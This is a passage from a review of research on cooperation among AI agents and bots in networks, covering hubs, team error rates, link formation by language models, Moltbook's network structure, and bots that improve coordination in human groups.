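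When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown a similar tendency in an earlier study. But when two-thirds of the population started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive strategies took over in 52–77% of runs.

Fixed partners could help newer models more than they helped GPT-4 if the newer models defect in single encounters but return cooperation in long ones, but *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. The study tested Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and added 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the total stayed below the target of 120, everyone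 risked losing what they had left.

Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lower their earnings. When asked separately, several correctly identified which choice would earn more, but this hardly changed what they did. Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered. In Fardnia's experiment, by contrast, agents with a selfish goal cooperated more. Agents with such fixed habits would cooperate at similar rates on any network, because neither their partners nor the payoffs would affect their choices much.

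Other new models do change with experience. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents must clean a river so that apples can grow for everyone, but cleaning takes effort they could spend picking apples. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Cleaning and earnings stayed high with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4, although participation declined somewhat with Opus. The agents' notes suggest that some credited their earnings to picking apples and overlooked the cleaning that had made the apples grow. Such agents learn from their own results, so a cluster of cooperators would persist only if its members could tell that their high earnings depended on cooperation.

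Selection among newer models also depends on whom they compete with. Huynh and colleagues used the earnings from mixed groups to simulate populations that copied the more successful model. When the whole population was one group of six, the model that contributed least took over, because group members share the same pool and whoever contributes less keeps more. In a larger population that formed random groups of six, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. Low contributors still earned more than others in their group, but their groups missed the target more often.

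## Hubs that fail or defect

In most of the experiments with language models, an agent's model and prompt affected cooperation more than its network did. In a centralized network, where most interaction passes through one or a few agents, their models and prompts can affect everyone else. The whole population benefits from a hub that works well, but also depends on it.

### Losing the best-connected players

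Perc (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation on scale-free networks subject to error and attack*, removed players from scale-free networks and measured how much cooperation remained in the long run. The networks began with 5,000 players, who had an average of four partners each. Perc removed players at random in one series of simulations and, in the other, always removed the player with the most partners at that moment. The remaining players compared total payoffs, as in Santos and Pacheco's simulations, and half of them started as cooperators.

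Removing up to 6% of the players at random had practically no effect on cooperation at any temptation to defect (T). Removing the best-connected 3% (150 players) replaced 87% of the cooperators with defectors at T = 2. The damage was smaller at lower temptations, where cooperation depends less on hubs. In the snowdrift game, the same removals had almost no effect when cooperators gave up little, and a severe effect when they gave up nearly as much as they gained.

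The difference arises because random removal seldom hits a hub. Most players in such a network have few partners, and about half have only two. By the standard formula for these networks, the 150 best-connected players are involved in more than a third of all links, compared with about 6% for 150 random players.

Perc attributes the collapse to the loss of differences in degree; removing players at random left those differences almost unchanged. The network also breaks into separate pieces once about 2.8% of the best-connected players are gone, close to the point where the damage levelled off when the temptation to defect was high. Removing hubs has both effects, so the simulations do not show how much each contributes. Losing hubs would probably matter less if players compared average payoffs.

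A defecting hub, unlike a missing one, still influences its partners. *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that hubs' initial strategies affect both the final level of cooperation and how fast a population reaches it.

### Five agents out of fifty

In *NetworkGames*, Xuan Qiu tested the influence of hubs among language models. Fifty agents running on Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, played a prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds on a scale-free network. Each agent chose its move separately for each neighbour. The payoffs were the same as in Tonini and Galke's experiment with teams.

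Each agent's prompt assigned it one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and included the pair's earlier moves, the opponent's type and the share of the agent's neighbours who had cooperated in the last round. In two-player matches, types that put feelings first cooperated 76% of the time, compared with 22% for types that put logic first.

Qiu then changed only the five agents with the most neighbours, giving them all a prosocial type, ESFJ, in one version and a more self-interested type, ENTJ, in another. The ENTJ prompt described a confident leader who pursues success and efficiency, but it did not tell the agent to defect. The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated, averaged over the rounds. In the larger networks, the hubs were again the best-connected tenth of the agents.

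| Network | Random hubs | Prosocial hubs | Self-interested hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, main run | 43.8% | 67.5% | 28.0% |
| 50 agents, second run | 56.5% | 70.4% | 36.8% |
| 50 agents, third run | 49.2% | 54.8% | 27.5% |
| 100 agents | 46.0% | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| 300 agents | 46.2% | 61.5% | 38.8% |

The effect had the same direction in every run, but the main run overstates how much prosocial hubs help. They added 24 points to cooperation in that run and only 6 in the third. Self-interested hubs did more consistent damage, lowering cooperation by 16 to 22 points in the three runs with 50 agents. With 300 agents, the gap between the two kinds of hub shrank from 39.5 points to 22.7. Qiu suggests that agents far from the hubs could form their own cooperative groups in the larger network.

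The five hubs are a tenth of the population, but in a network of this size and type they are usually on about half of the links. Part of the effect is therefore direct, because a link cannot count as mutual cooperation if the hub on it defects. If cooperation on the hubs' links fell from 43.8% to 12% and nothing else changed, the overall rate would drop to 28%. The rise to 67.5% is harder to explain this way, because it would require mutual cooperation on about 91% of the hubs' links, including those to partners whose types seldom cooperate. Prosocial hubs therefore probably made other agents more cooperative too.

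That influence seems to have come from one line in the prompt, which described how an agent's neighbours had behaved. When Qiu removed it, cooperation fell to between 23% and 25% on every network tested. Removing the record of earlier moves hardly changed cooperation in matches between pairs. The agents apparently followed their assigned personality and the majority of their neighbours, and a hub appears in many agents' summaries of their neighbours. In the earlier simulations, by contrast, hubs spread cooperation because their high earnings led others to copy them.

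Another limitation is that the experiment tested only hubs with personality prompts, and a model that became a hub without such a prompt might behave differently. In pairs, the same model cooperated only 7% of the time when it had neither a personality prompt nor information about its opponent's type.

### Three kinds of network

*NetworkGames* also compares networks on which personalities were spread evenly. It created the small-world networks by moving either 10% or 50% of the links in a ring.

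| | Regular | Small-world, 10% moved | Small-world, 50% moved | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, main run | 47.8% | 45.6% | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| Cooperation, second run | 64.6% | 62.7% | 58.1% | 54.5% |
| Cooperation, third run | 52.1% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| Clustering | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Average distance in links | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Qiu concludes that shortcuts let defection spread, while the tight clustering of a regular network protects cooperators. The measurements in the table contradict this explanation. The regular network had the least clustering of the four, and the distances between its agents were shorter than in the small-world network with few shortcuts. Its distinguishing feature was that every agent had exactly four partners.

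The regular network had the most cooperation in all three runs, and again with 100 and 300 agents. But its cooperation rate varied by 17 percentage points between runs, while the four networks never differed by more than 11 points within a run. The ranking also depended on the model. With Gemma 3, the scale-free network had the most cooperation, 18.2% compared with 14.3% on the regular network. With Qwen2.5, the two tied at 6.3%.

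### Errors in teams with a shared goal

Agents that share a goal gain nothing by defecting, but one agent's mistake can still spoil the team's result. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks included financial analysis, web research, programming, and planning in the game Minecraft. Single agents and teams had the same total budget for reasoning.

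In an independent team, agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A centralized team had an orchestrator, an agent that handed out subtasks and checked the results. In a peer-to-peer team, every agent debated with all the others. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct links between the other agents.

| Team | Error factor | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Turns per task |
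|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
| Peer-to-peer | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 |

The error factor estimates, from the record of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. A factor of 17 for independent teams does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed 53% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, and the average success rates in the table give even smaller differences. Once they took other features of the teams into account, the error factor by itself did not significantly predict performance.

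Central checking reduced some kinds of error. Single agents contradicted themselves at rates of 12.3% to 18.7%, compared with 9.1% for centralized teams. They failed to use earlier information at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. Peer-to-peer teams came fairly close to centralized ones, at 11.5% and 11.2% respectively, so agents can also check one another without a centre.

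Whether this was worth the extra messages depended on the task. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. Centralized teams solved 63.1% of these tasks and peer-to-peer teams 60.9%, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, a single agent solved 56.8% and a centralized team only 28.2%. The orchestrator split simple jobs into unnecessary steps, for example by assigning one agent to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

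### What a central checker can catch

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple theory of error checking. It assumes that each worker independently makes an error with the same probability, and that the team fails if any error reaches the final result. A hub that sees all the results catches each error with some fixed probability.

Suppose four workers each independently make an error 10% of the time, and any uncaught error makes the team fail. If no one checks their work, the team fails 34% of the time. If the hub catches three in four errors, the team fails 9.6% of the time, slightly less often than one worker alone. But if the hub also ruins a sound combined result 10% of the time, the failure rate rises to about 19%.

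*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* relates the theory to the factors of 17.2 and 4.4, but these factors don't measure the same thing as the theory. In the theory, a team of four agents can fail at most four times as often as one agent. The factor of 17.2 came from teams of no more than four agents, so it is too large to be the theory's ratio of failure rates.

If a hub runs on the same model as its workers, their errors may not be independent, and the hub may miss the mistakes they have in common. Using different models might help, but early results are mixed. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed peer-to-peer teams scored 2 points higher. Among centralized teams, those with strong workers and a weak hub did better than those with weak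 workers and a strong hub.

Some of the benefit of a centre comes from combining several estimates. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents tracked a value that changed step by step. The accumulated error in a chain, where one agent at a time updated the value, was 1.77 times that of a star and 1.69 times that of a mesh, where all agents are linked. The star and the mesh did about equally well because averaging reduces random errors in both.

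Averaging does not correct an error that everyone accepts. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Spark to Fire* that a single false claim spread to all agents in a star network, 98% in a peer-to-peer network and 92% in a layered chain.

### Coordinating without an appointed leader

A central agent can also set one plan for everyone. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents manage without an appointed centre in *AGENTSNET*. Networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to solve five problems by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The problems were to agree on a value, elect one leader, form pairs, split into groups so that no two neighbours were in the same group, and select coordinators so that every link had a coordinator on at least one end. A run counted as solved only if the whole network got it right.

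| Model | Agree on a value | Elect a leader | Form pairs | Choose groups | Select coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 75% | 62% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 55% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 69% | 36% | 32% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 19% | 18% | 14% | 8% |

The better models could nearly always elect a leader, so a small team may not need its developer to appoint one. They had more trouble when neighbours needed different roles. Some agents agreed on a plan too late to carry it out, and others followed their own plans without telling anyone. An agent that assigned roles at the start could prevent both problems.

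Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of up to 100 agents, where its success rate fell to nearly zero on all five problems. The strict scoring accounts for some of the drop. If each agent independently gave the right answer 97% of the time, a network of 16 would succeed 61% of the time and a network of 100 only 5%. The test used one inexpensive model from 2024, so it doesn't show how many agents running current models could coordinate.

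Agents generally believed what their neighbours told them, which can make a leader's mistake damaging. In one run, four agents were all linked to one another, and three of them had correctly worked out that they needed three coordinators. In the last round, the fourth wrongly announced that the network was a star with itself at the centre and proposed to be the only coordinator. Two of the other three accepted this, although it contradicted what they had already worked out. The third noticed the contradiction and kept to the old plan, but the group still failed.

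Being linked to several others can also help an agent find mistakes. In another run, an agent saw that two of its neighbours, which were also linked to each other, had chosen the same group. It warned them both without being asked.

### Several linked hubs

If relying on one hub is a weakness, a network could have several hubs instead. The exact formula for weak selection supports this, since joined stars can favour cooperation but a single star cannot. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, calculated how the threshold depends on the way the stars are joined. The values below are for stars with very many leaves.

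| Arrangement | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| Two equal stars, hubs linked | 2.5 |
| Two stars, one with 10 times as many leaves | 4.5 |
| Two stars, one with 100 times as many leaves | 27 |
| Ten equal stars, hubs linked in a ring | 1.6 |
| Many equal stars, hubs linked only to one top hub | 2 |

Two hubs keep the benefit only if they are similar in size. If one star has α times as many leaves as the other, the threshold is (8 + α + 1/α)/4, which grows with α, so a much smaller second hub adds little.

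Ten hubs linked in a ring have the same threshold as ten hubs all linked to one another, with ten links between hubs instead of 45. The ring also withstands the failure of a hub better than the arrangement with a top hub, where losing the top hub splits the population into single stars, none of which can favour cooperation. If one hub in the ring fails, its leaves lose their only partner, but the other nine stars remain connected in a row.

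Simulations with stronger selection also suggest that cooperation needs some contact between hubs. In *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009), players with few links separated the hubs and kept switching strategy. Cooperation was lower because a defecting hub could go on exploiting these players when they cooperated, and it had no direct contact with more successful cooperating hubs. Nath and colleagues found that too much contact also reduced cooperation. In their simulations, overall cooperation and the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs peaked at the same intermediate level of linking.

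These models leave out the extra work and errors that links can add in a working team. Kim and colleagues tested hybrid teams, which add direct links between workers to a centralized team. The added links raised the number of turns per task from 27.7 to 44.3 and the rate of coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%, and the teams solved no more tasks. The study did not test teams with several orchestrators.

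## The networks AI agents form by themselves

Hubs can spread or destroy cooperation, so it matters whether the networks that AI agents form have them. In most experiments so far, researchers decided which agents were linked. When language models choose their own links, they tend to pick agents that already have many partners and agents that resemble them, which produces hubs and separate groups of similar agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, also developed hubs, but most of its links run one way, and people were behind an unknown share of its activity.

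### Choosing partners from a list

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, tested language models for three tendencies that shape human networks: preferential attachment, homophily and triadic closure (linking to the partners of one's partners). The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

To test for preferential attachment, the tendency to link to well-connected agents, researchers grew networks of 200 agents. Each newcomer read a description of the existing links and chose a partner. Every model favoured well-connected agents, GPT-3.5 least strongly. Newer models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 tended to choose the agent with the most links, so their networks looked like stars. This could matter for cooperation, because weak selection cannot favour it on a single star.

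In networks of 50 agents, the models also preferred candidates who shared partners with them, and candidates with the same hobby, location or favourite colour. Colour mattered about as much as hobby, although it is little help in predicting whether two agents would get on.

Papachristou and Yuan then gave the models profiles from real networks and asked them to choose among 15 students at a college or 5 employees of a company. The table shows how strongly a candidate's popularity, similarity to the chooser and number of shared partners affected the choice. Zero means no effect, and a value of 2.13 for similarity means that a candidate one standard deviation more similar to the chooser had about eight times the odds of being chosen.

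| Model | College: popularity | College: similarity | College: shared partners | Company: popularity | Company: similarity | Company: shared partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 1.06 | −0.94 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 1.38 | −0.85 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | −2.44 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 | 0.28 | 2.43 | 0.84 | 1.04 | −0.36 | 0.71 |

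Similarity had the largest effect at the college for most models, but in the company it made a link less likely, because agents playing employees preferred to link to managers. Homophily in these models therefore depends on what the links are for. Agents looking for help with a task might choose partners unlike themselves.

### Sorted by politics

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million choices from four models. Each network started with four linked agents. Each newcomer saw a random sample of members, along with how many links each had, and chose a fixed number of those members as partners. When newcomers had only this information, they almost always chose the best-connected members of the sample.

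Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then gave every agent one label, such as liberal or conservative. These networks had 350 agents, and each newcomer chose three partners from a sample of 50. The table shows the finished networks' assortativity, which is 0 if agents link without regard to the label and 1 if they link only to their own group.

| Model | Politics | Religious practice | Age | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
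| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

For two groups with equal numbers of links, this measure equals r in the earlier example of two camps, where a fraction (1 − r)/2 of meetings were between members of different camps. So only 1% to 3% of links joined liberals and conservatives. Camps this separate have little to gain from learning to cooperate with each other.

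Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that shared beliefs divide agents much more than traits such as age. Their figures support this for politics but not for religious practice, which averages 0.75 across the four models, compared with 0.83 for age.

With GPT-4o Mini, political labels also made agents with few links less likely to connect to hubs, and the average distance between agents rose from 2.5 links without labels to 3.3 with them.

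The prompt may explain much of the sorting. It gave each newcomer its own label and only the label and number of links of each candidate, so there was little else to base a choice on. Because agents did not know how candidates behaved and could not drop a partner later, the experiment shows how models use labels but not whether they would avoid defectors.

### Hubs on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment, vote and follow one another. Most run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals to read the site and decide whether to write something. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented by October, out of more than 1.5 million registered. They cite the security firm Wiz, which found that about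 17,000 people controlled the registered agents.

Researchers study the site's structure by drawing a link from each commenter to the agent it responded to. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1.5 million comments among 39,924 agents this way. The average agent received comments from 14 others, the median agent from 6 and the most popular from 1,031. The distribution roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, so about a third as many agents have twice as many commenters. The number of agents declines more slowly than in most scale-free networks, but the power law does not fit the most popular agents well.

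Other measurements also show concentrated attention. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming links. In *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days, the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement and 46% of total betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others.

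The number of comments agents wrote was even more unequal than the number they received. The median agent in Sodano's data wrote one comment, while the busiest wrote 120,969, or 8% of the total. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise found that a few accounts wrote a very large share of the comments, but that no agent dominated for long among those who received them.

An account on Moltbook could become a hub by commenting on thousands of posts, whether or not anyone took an interest in it. In the experiments on preferential attachment, an agent became a hub because newcomers chose to connect to it, so Moltbook's hubs do not confirm those experiments.

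### Links that run one way

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that in Moltbook's first three and a half days, only 19.7% of links were returned and 93.5% of comments received no reply. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) put the share of returned links at 1.09% over the first two weeks.

The two figures differ partly because the papers defined links differently. Holtz counted replies to comments, whereas Li counted only comments on another agent's posts, so an agent that answered every comment under its own post would still have returned no links. Li's data also include 5 February, when four accounts flooded the site with about 118,000 comments. In addition, 39% of all comments in Li's data had no author's name, which could hide some returned links. Holtz's figure is the better estimate for the opening days. It is just below the 20–30% that Li gives as typical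 of human networks, and further below the 30–70% that Holtz cites for some human sites.

Conversations may have become less one-sided later. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13% of discussions with at least 25 comments over the first eight months consisted entirely of direct replies to the post. Most of these discussions still went only about three levels deep.

Instructions can also change how often agents reply, so low reciprocity is not a fixed property of language models. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook and told them to answer comments on their posts in every session.

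Sodano and colleagues, who measured one-way attention differently, found that 99.9% of agents belong to a single connected network if the direction of links is ignored. The largest group in which every agent can reach every other by following links in their proper direction contains only 33.5% of agents. Part of this gap arises because at least a quarter of the agents wrote no comments, so no path could start from them. Even agents in the smaller group don't necessarily respond to each other. If A comments on B, B on C, and C on A, all three can reach one another, though none gets a response from the agent it commented on.

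### Removing the busiest agents

Sodano and colleagues also removed agents from the network and measured the largest connected piece that remained, ignoring the direction of links. The table gives its size as a share of the original.

| Agents removed | At random | Those with the most commenters | Those who commented on the most others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
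| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing 20% of the agents at random did little damage to the network beyond the loss of those agents. Removing the most active commenters did far more damage, much as Perc's simulated networks broke apart when they lost their hubs.

The result is weaker evidence about Moltbook's ability to function. Many agents were probably connected to the rest only because a mass commenter had once commented on their posts. Removing that commenter disconnects such an agent from the measured network, but the agent can still read the site and comment on anyone's posts. The calculation also assumes that the remaining agents form no new links. In AIhub's *Emergence of fragility in LLM-based social networks* (2026), Francesco Bertolotti, who worked on the study, said it was still unclear whether the fragility would last or was an effect of the site's early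 days.

### How much people directed

Li tried to separate scheduled agents from those that people prompted by hand. Scheduled agents should post at more regular intervals, since a person may prompt an agent at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their average, and classified agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted often enough for this test. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

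Irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is involved, even though regular timing is good evidence of automation. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may post off schedule because someone mentioned it, because the site limited its requests or because its owner's laptop shut down. *Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents, yet their median gap between actions was under four minutes, and for many it was under one minute, a pace no person could keep up by hand.

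Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown after a security breach, which forced owners to log their agents in again. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people were operating them. But an owner could log an agent in quickly without writing its posts. Li also attributes a later rise in regular posting to scheduled agents that needed no reconfiguration, which contradicts the claim that owners had to log their agents in again.

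The 15.3% is therefore better read as the share of tested agents with clear signs of a schedule than as an estimate of how many acted on their own. Even a fully scheduled agent follows instructions that its owner wrote, which is why Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid of people and AI.

### After the rush

Moltbook's active population peaked at about 124,000 agents a week during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. By early October 2026, De Marzo and colleagues counted roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of new active agents. The data in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) show no break in activity when Meta bought the site on 10 March.

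Few agents stayed long. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) identified 30,076 agents that ran on a schedule and wrote enough to analyse, but only 7,646 of them were active in two or more calendar weeks. Most measurements of links come from the launch, so they mainly describe newcomers.

### From comments to cooperation

Commenting is not a social dilemma, because a comment takes an agent little effort, may not benefit the recipient, and gives neither side a clear way to exploit the other. The Moltbook data show who paid attention to whom, but not which agents cooperated or whether cooperation spread.

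One-way links can hinder cooperation because reciprocity depends on agents returning help. Most models of cooperation on networks assume that two linked agents can each help the other. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit to help another, which returns help worth b units only some of the time. If agents returned help as often as they returned links in Holtz's data, b would have to exceed about 5 for the first agent to gain. At Li's rate, b would have to exceed 92. Agents might return help more readily than comments, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the required benefit rises as replies become rare. Short stays also make reciprocity harder, since an agent that leaves after a week can't return help later.

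It is also unclear which of Moltbook's hubs other agents would copy. Some hubs receive comments from many agents, so they have at least attracted readers. Others have many links because they comment on many agents' posts, but most of those comments may go unanswered, and there is no payoff by which to judge whether their behaviour is worth copying.

### Who decides which agents meet

AI agents can choose partners only from the agents they can find. A developer decides which agents in a team can exchange messages, a marketplace operator decides which offers appear first, and a communication protocol determines which systems can connect.

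On Moltbook, agents met largely through the feed. Li estimated that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents came from comments on new posts, compared with 0.8% through mentions and 0.5% through trending posts. These estimates are indirect, because Li inferred how an agent had found a post from the post's number of upvotes. But they fit how the agents operate, since most start up, read what the site shows them and respond to some of it.

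The site also enrols every new agent in five default communities. One of them, called "general", received 68% of all posts in Holtz's data. This concentration may therefore come largely from the default setting rather than the agents' own preferences, and the site's owner could change that setting without altering the agents.

### Small changes with large effects

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that understanding each agent is not enough to predict how a network of them will behave, because small changes in the agents or their links can greatly alter that behaviour. Errors can pass from one agent to the next, links can shift as agents join or leave, and agents built on the same model can fail in the same way at the same time.

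The experiments on link choice support the claim that small changes in agents can reshape a network. With the same prompt, about half of links connected a man and a woman when the agents ran on Llama 4 Scout, but only about 8% did when they ran on GPT-4o Mini. A developer who switched models to save money could unintentionally divide a population by gender.

The evidence on changing links is mixed. In theory, removing a few accounts would break up Sodano's network. But after the shutdown logged every agent out, agents kept meeting through the feed, whichever accounts had returned. New posts still accounted for 87.7% of first contacts, almost the same share as over the whole period.

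Moltbook also offers little evidence that errors spread from agent to agent. Holtz found that agents were only 2.9 links apart on average, so a false claim could in principle have reached nearly everyone in a few steps. But when Li traced six themes that had made headlines, including a mock religion and manifestos against humanity, about 91% of the material was in opening posts rather than replies. These ideas seem to have spread more by broadcast than by conversation.

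The evidence better supports the argument about shared causes. Many agents wrote about "my human", a phrase in the instructions Moltbook gave to all of them. Its share fell from 17.2% before the shutdown to 4.4% afterwards, which Li attributes to a disruption in the site's suggestions to agents. A line in a shared file can therefore change what many agents write at the same time, even if they aren't linked.

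## AI agents placed among people

People on Moltbook mostly took part through their agents. On other networks, people and programs are neighbours, and a program can affect how people treat one another. The first experiments on such mixed networks used bots, simple programs that follow a few fixed rules. Some recent experiments have used language models.

### Three bots in a colouring task

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave groups of 20 a puzzle to solve together. Each player chose green, orange or purple, could switch at any time and saw only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to ensure that no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone's pay depended on how quickly the group succeeded. The experiment used 4,000 people in 230 networks, which were grown by preferential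 attachment and so had hubs.

In 180 of the networks, bots replaced three people. A bot changed colour when that reduced its conflicts with its neighbours and otherwise kept its colour, except that some bots picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The bots occupied the three best-connected positions, the three least connected or three random ones. With three levels of randomness (0%, 10% and 30%), this made nine combinations.

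The agents clearly helped only when they had 10% randomness and held the best-connected positions. With this combination, 17 of 20 groups solved the puzzle, and the median time was 103 seconds. Of the groups made up only of people, 20 of 30 solved it, with a median of 232 seconds.

A little randomness helps because players get stuck. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange and a purple neighbour. Neither can change colour without clashing with someone else. If one of them turns orange anyway, its orange neighbour may be free to turn purple, and the conflict disappears. Bots with 10% randomness shortened such deadlocks, even between people who had no link to a bot. Bots without randomness made them last longer, and bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network.

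The evidence for this combination is moderate. Its p-value of 0.015 would not pass a strict correction for nine comparisons. But in a further experiment with 340 people, who knew they were playing with bots, groups solved the puzzle about as quickly.

The experiment posed a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma, because everyone wanted the same result and nobody could earn more by leaving a conflict in place. The economist Simon Gächter compared it to the stag hunt, in which hunters are tempted to go off alone after a rabbit. The experiment therefore shows that bots can help people find a solution, but it does not show that bots can persuade anyone to give something up.

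### Bots that suggest links

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) studied a real social dilemma with 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16. Cooperating cost a player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2. The game lasted 30 rounds, and after each round one person in each of 5% of pairs could make or cut a link.

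In most groups, each person had one bot and an average of 4.4 people as neighbours. Some bots only played the game, either cooperating every time or playing tit-for-tat, which means repeating the neighbour's last move. In groups with these bots, cooperation fell much as it did without bots. Other bots always cooperated and gave their neighbour an extra chance to change a link. Each row of the table shows the share of people who cooperated, averaged over eight groups.

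| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A link change with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| The chance to cut a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Much of the improvement came from extra chances to change partners, since random offers were enough to stop the decline in cooperation. But offers to link to cooperators gave defectors more people to exploit, and cooperation ended slightly lower than without bots. Offers to cut links to defectors let cooperators form clusters, where they gradually came to earn more than defectors.

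These cuts reduced the number of links at first, but by the last round it had recovered to the level of the groups without bots. As in Rand and colleagues' experiment with changing links, the higher rate of cooperation reflects a real change in behaviour.

In a second experiment, one bot with five links joined each of eight groups. It left neighbours who defected and looked for cooperators to link to. It suggested that cooperating neighbours cut links to defecting partners or, if all their partners cooperated, add a link to another cooperator. Cooperation again did significantly better than in groups without bots. By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's suggestions were for new links, which had done harm when bots suggested them from the start.

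### How many bots a network needs

Tit-for-tat bots failed in this experiment, but theory suggests that they could succeed in larger numbers. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) calculated how many bots are needed for cooperation to prevail among people who copy one another. In their model, each position in a regular network has the same probability, p, of holding a bot, and the remaining positions hold simulated people. These people play the donation game and copy their neighbours, preferring those with higher payoffs. The bots never change strategy, and in the basic version of the model nobody copies them.

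A neutral bot neither gives nor takes, so a cooperator pays nothing for having one as a neighbour. A reciprocating bot cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so a cooperator earns b − c from it and a defector earns nothing. Without bots, b/c must exceed k, the number of neighbours. When it does not, cooperators make up more than half of the people in the long run only if

p > (k·c/b − 1)/(k − 1) with reciprocating bots

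p > (k − b/c)/(k − 1) with neutral bots

With four neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 3, the network alone does not support cooperation. Cooperation needs bots in more than 1/9 of the positions if they reciprocate, or more than 1/3 if they are neutral.

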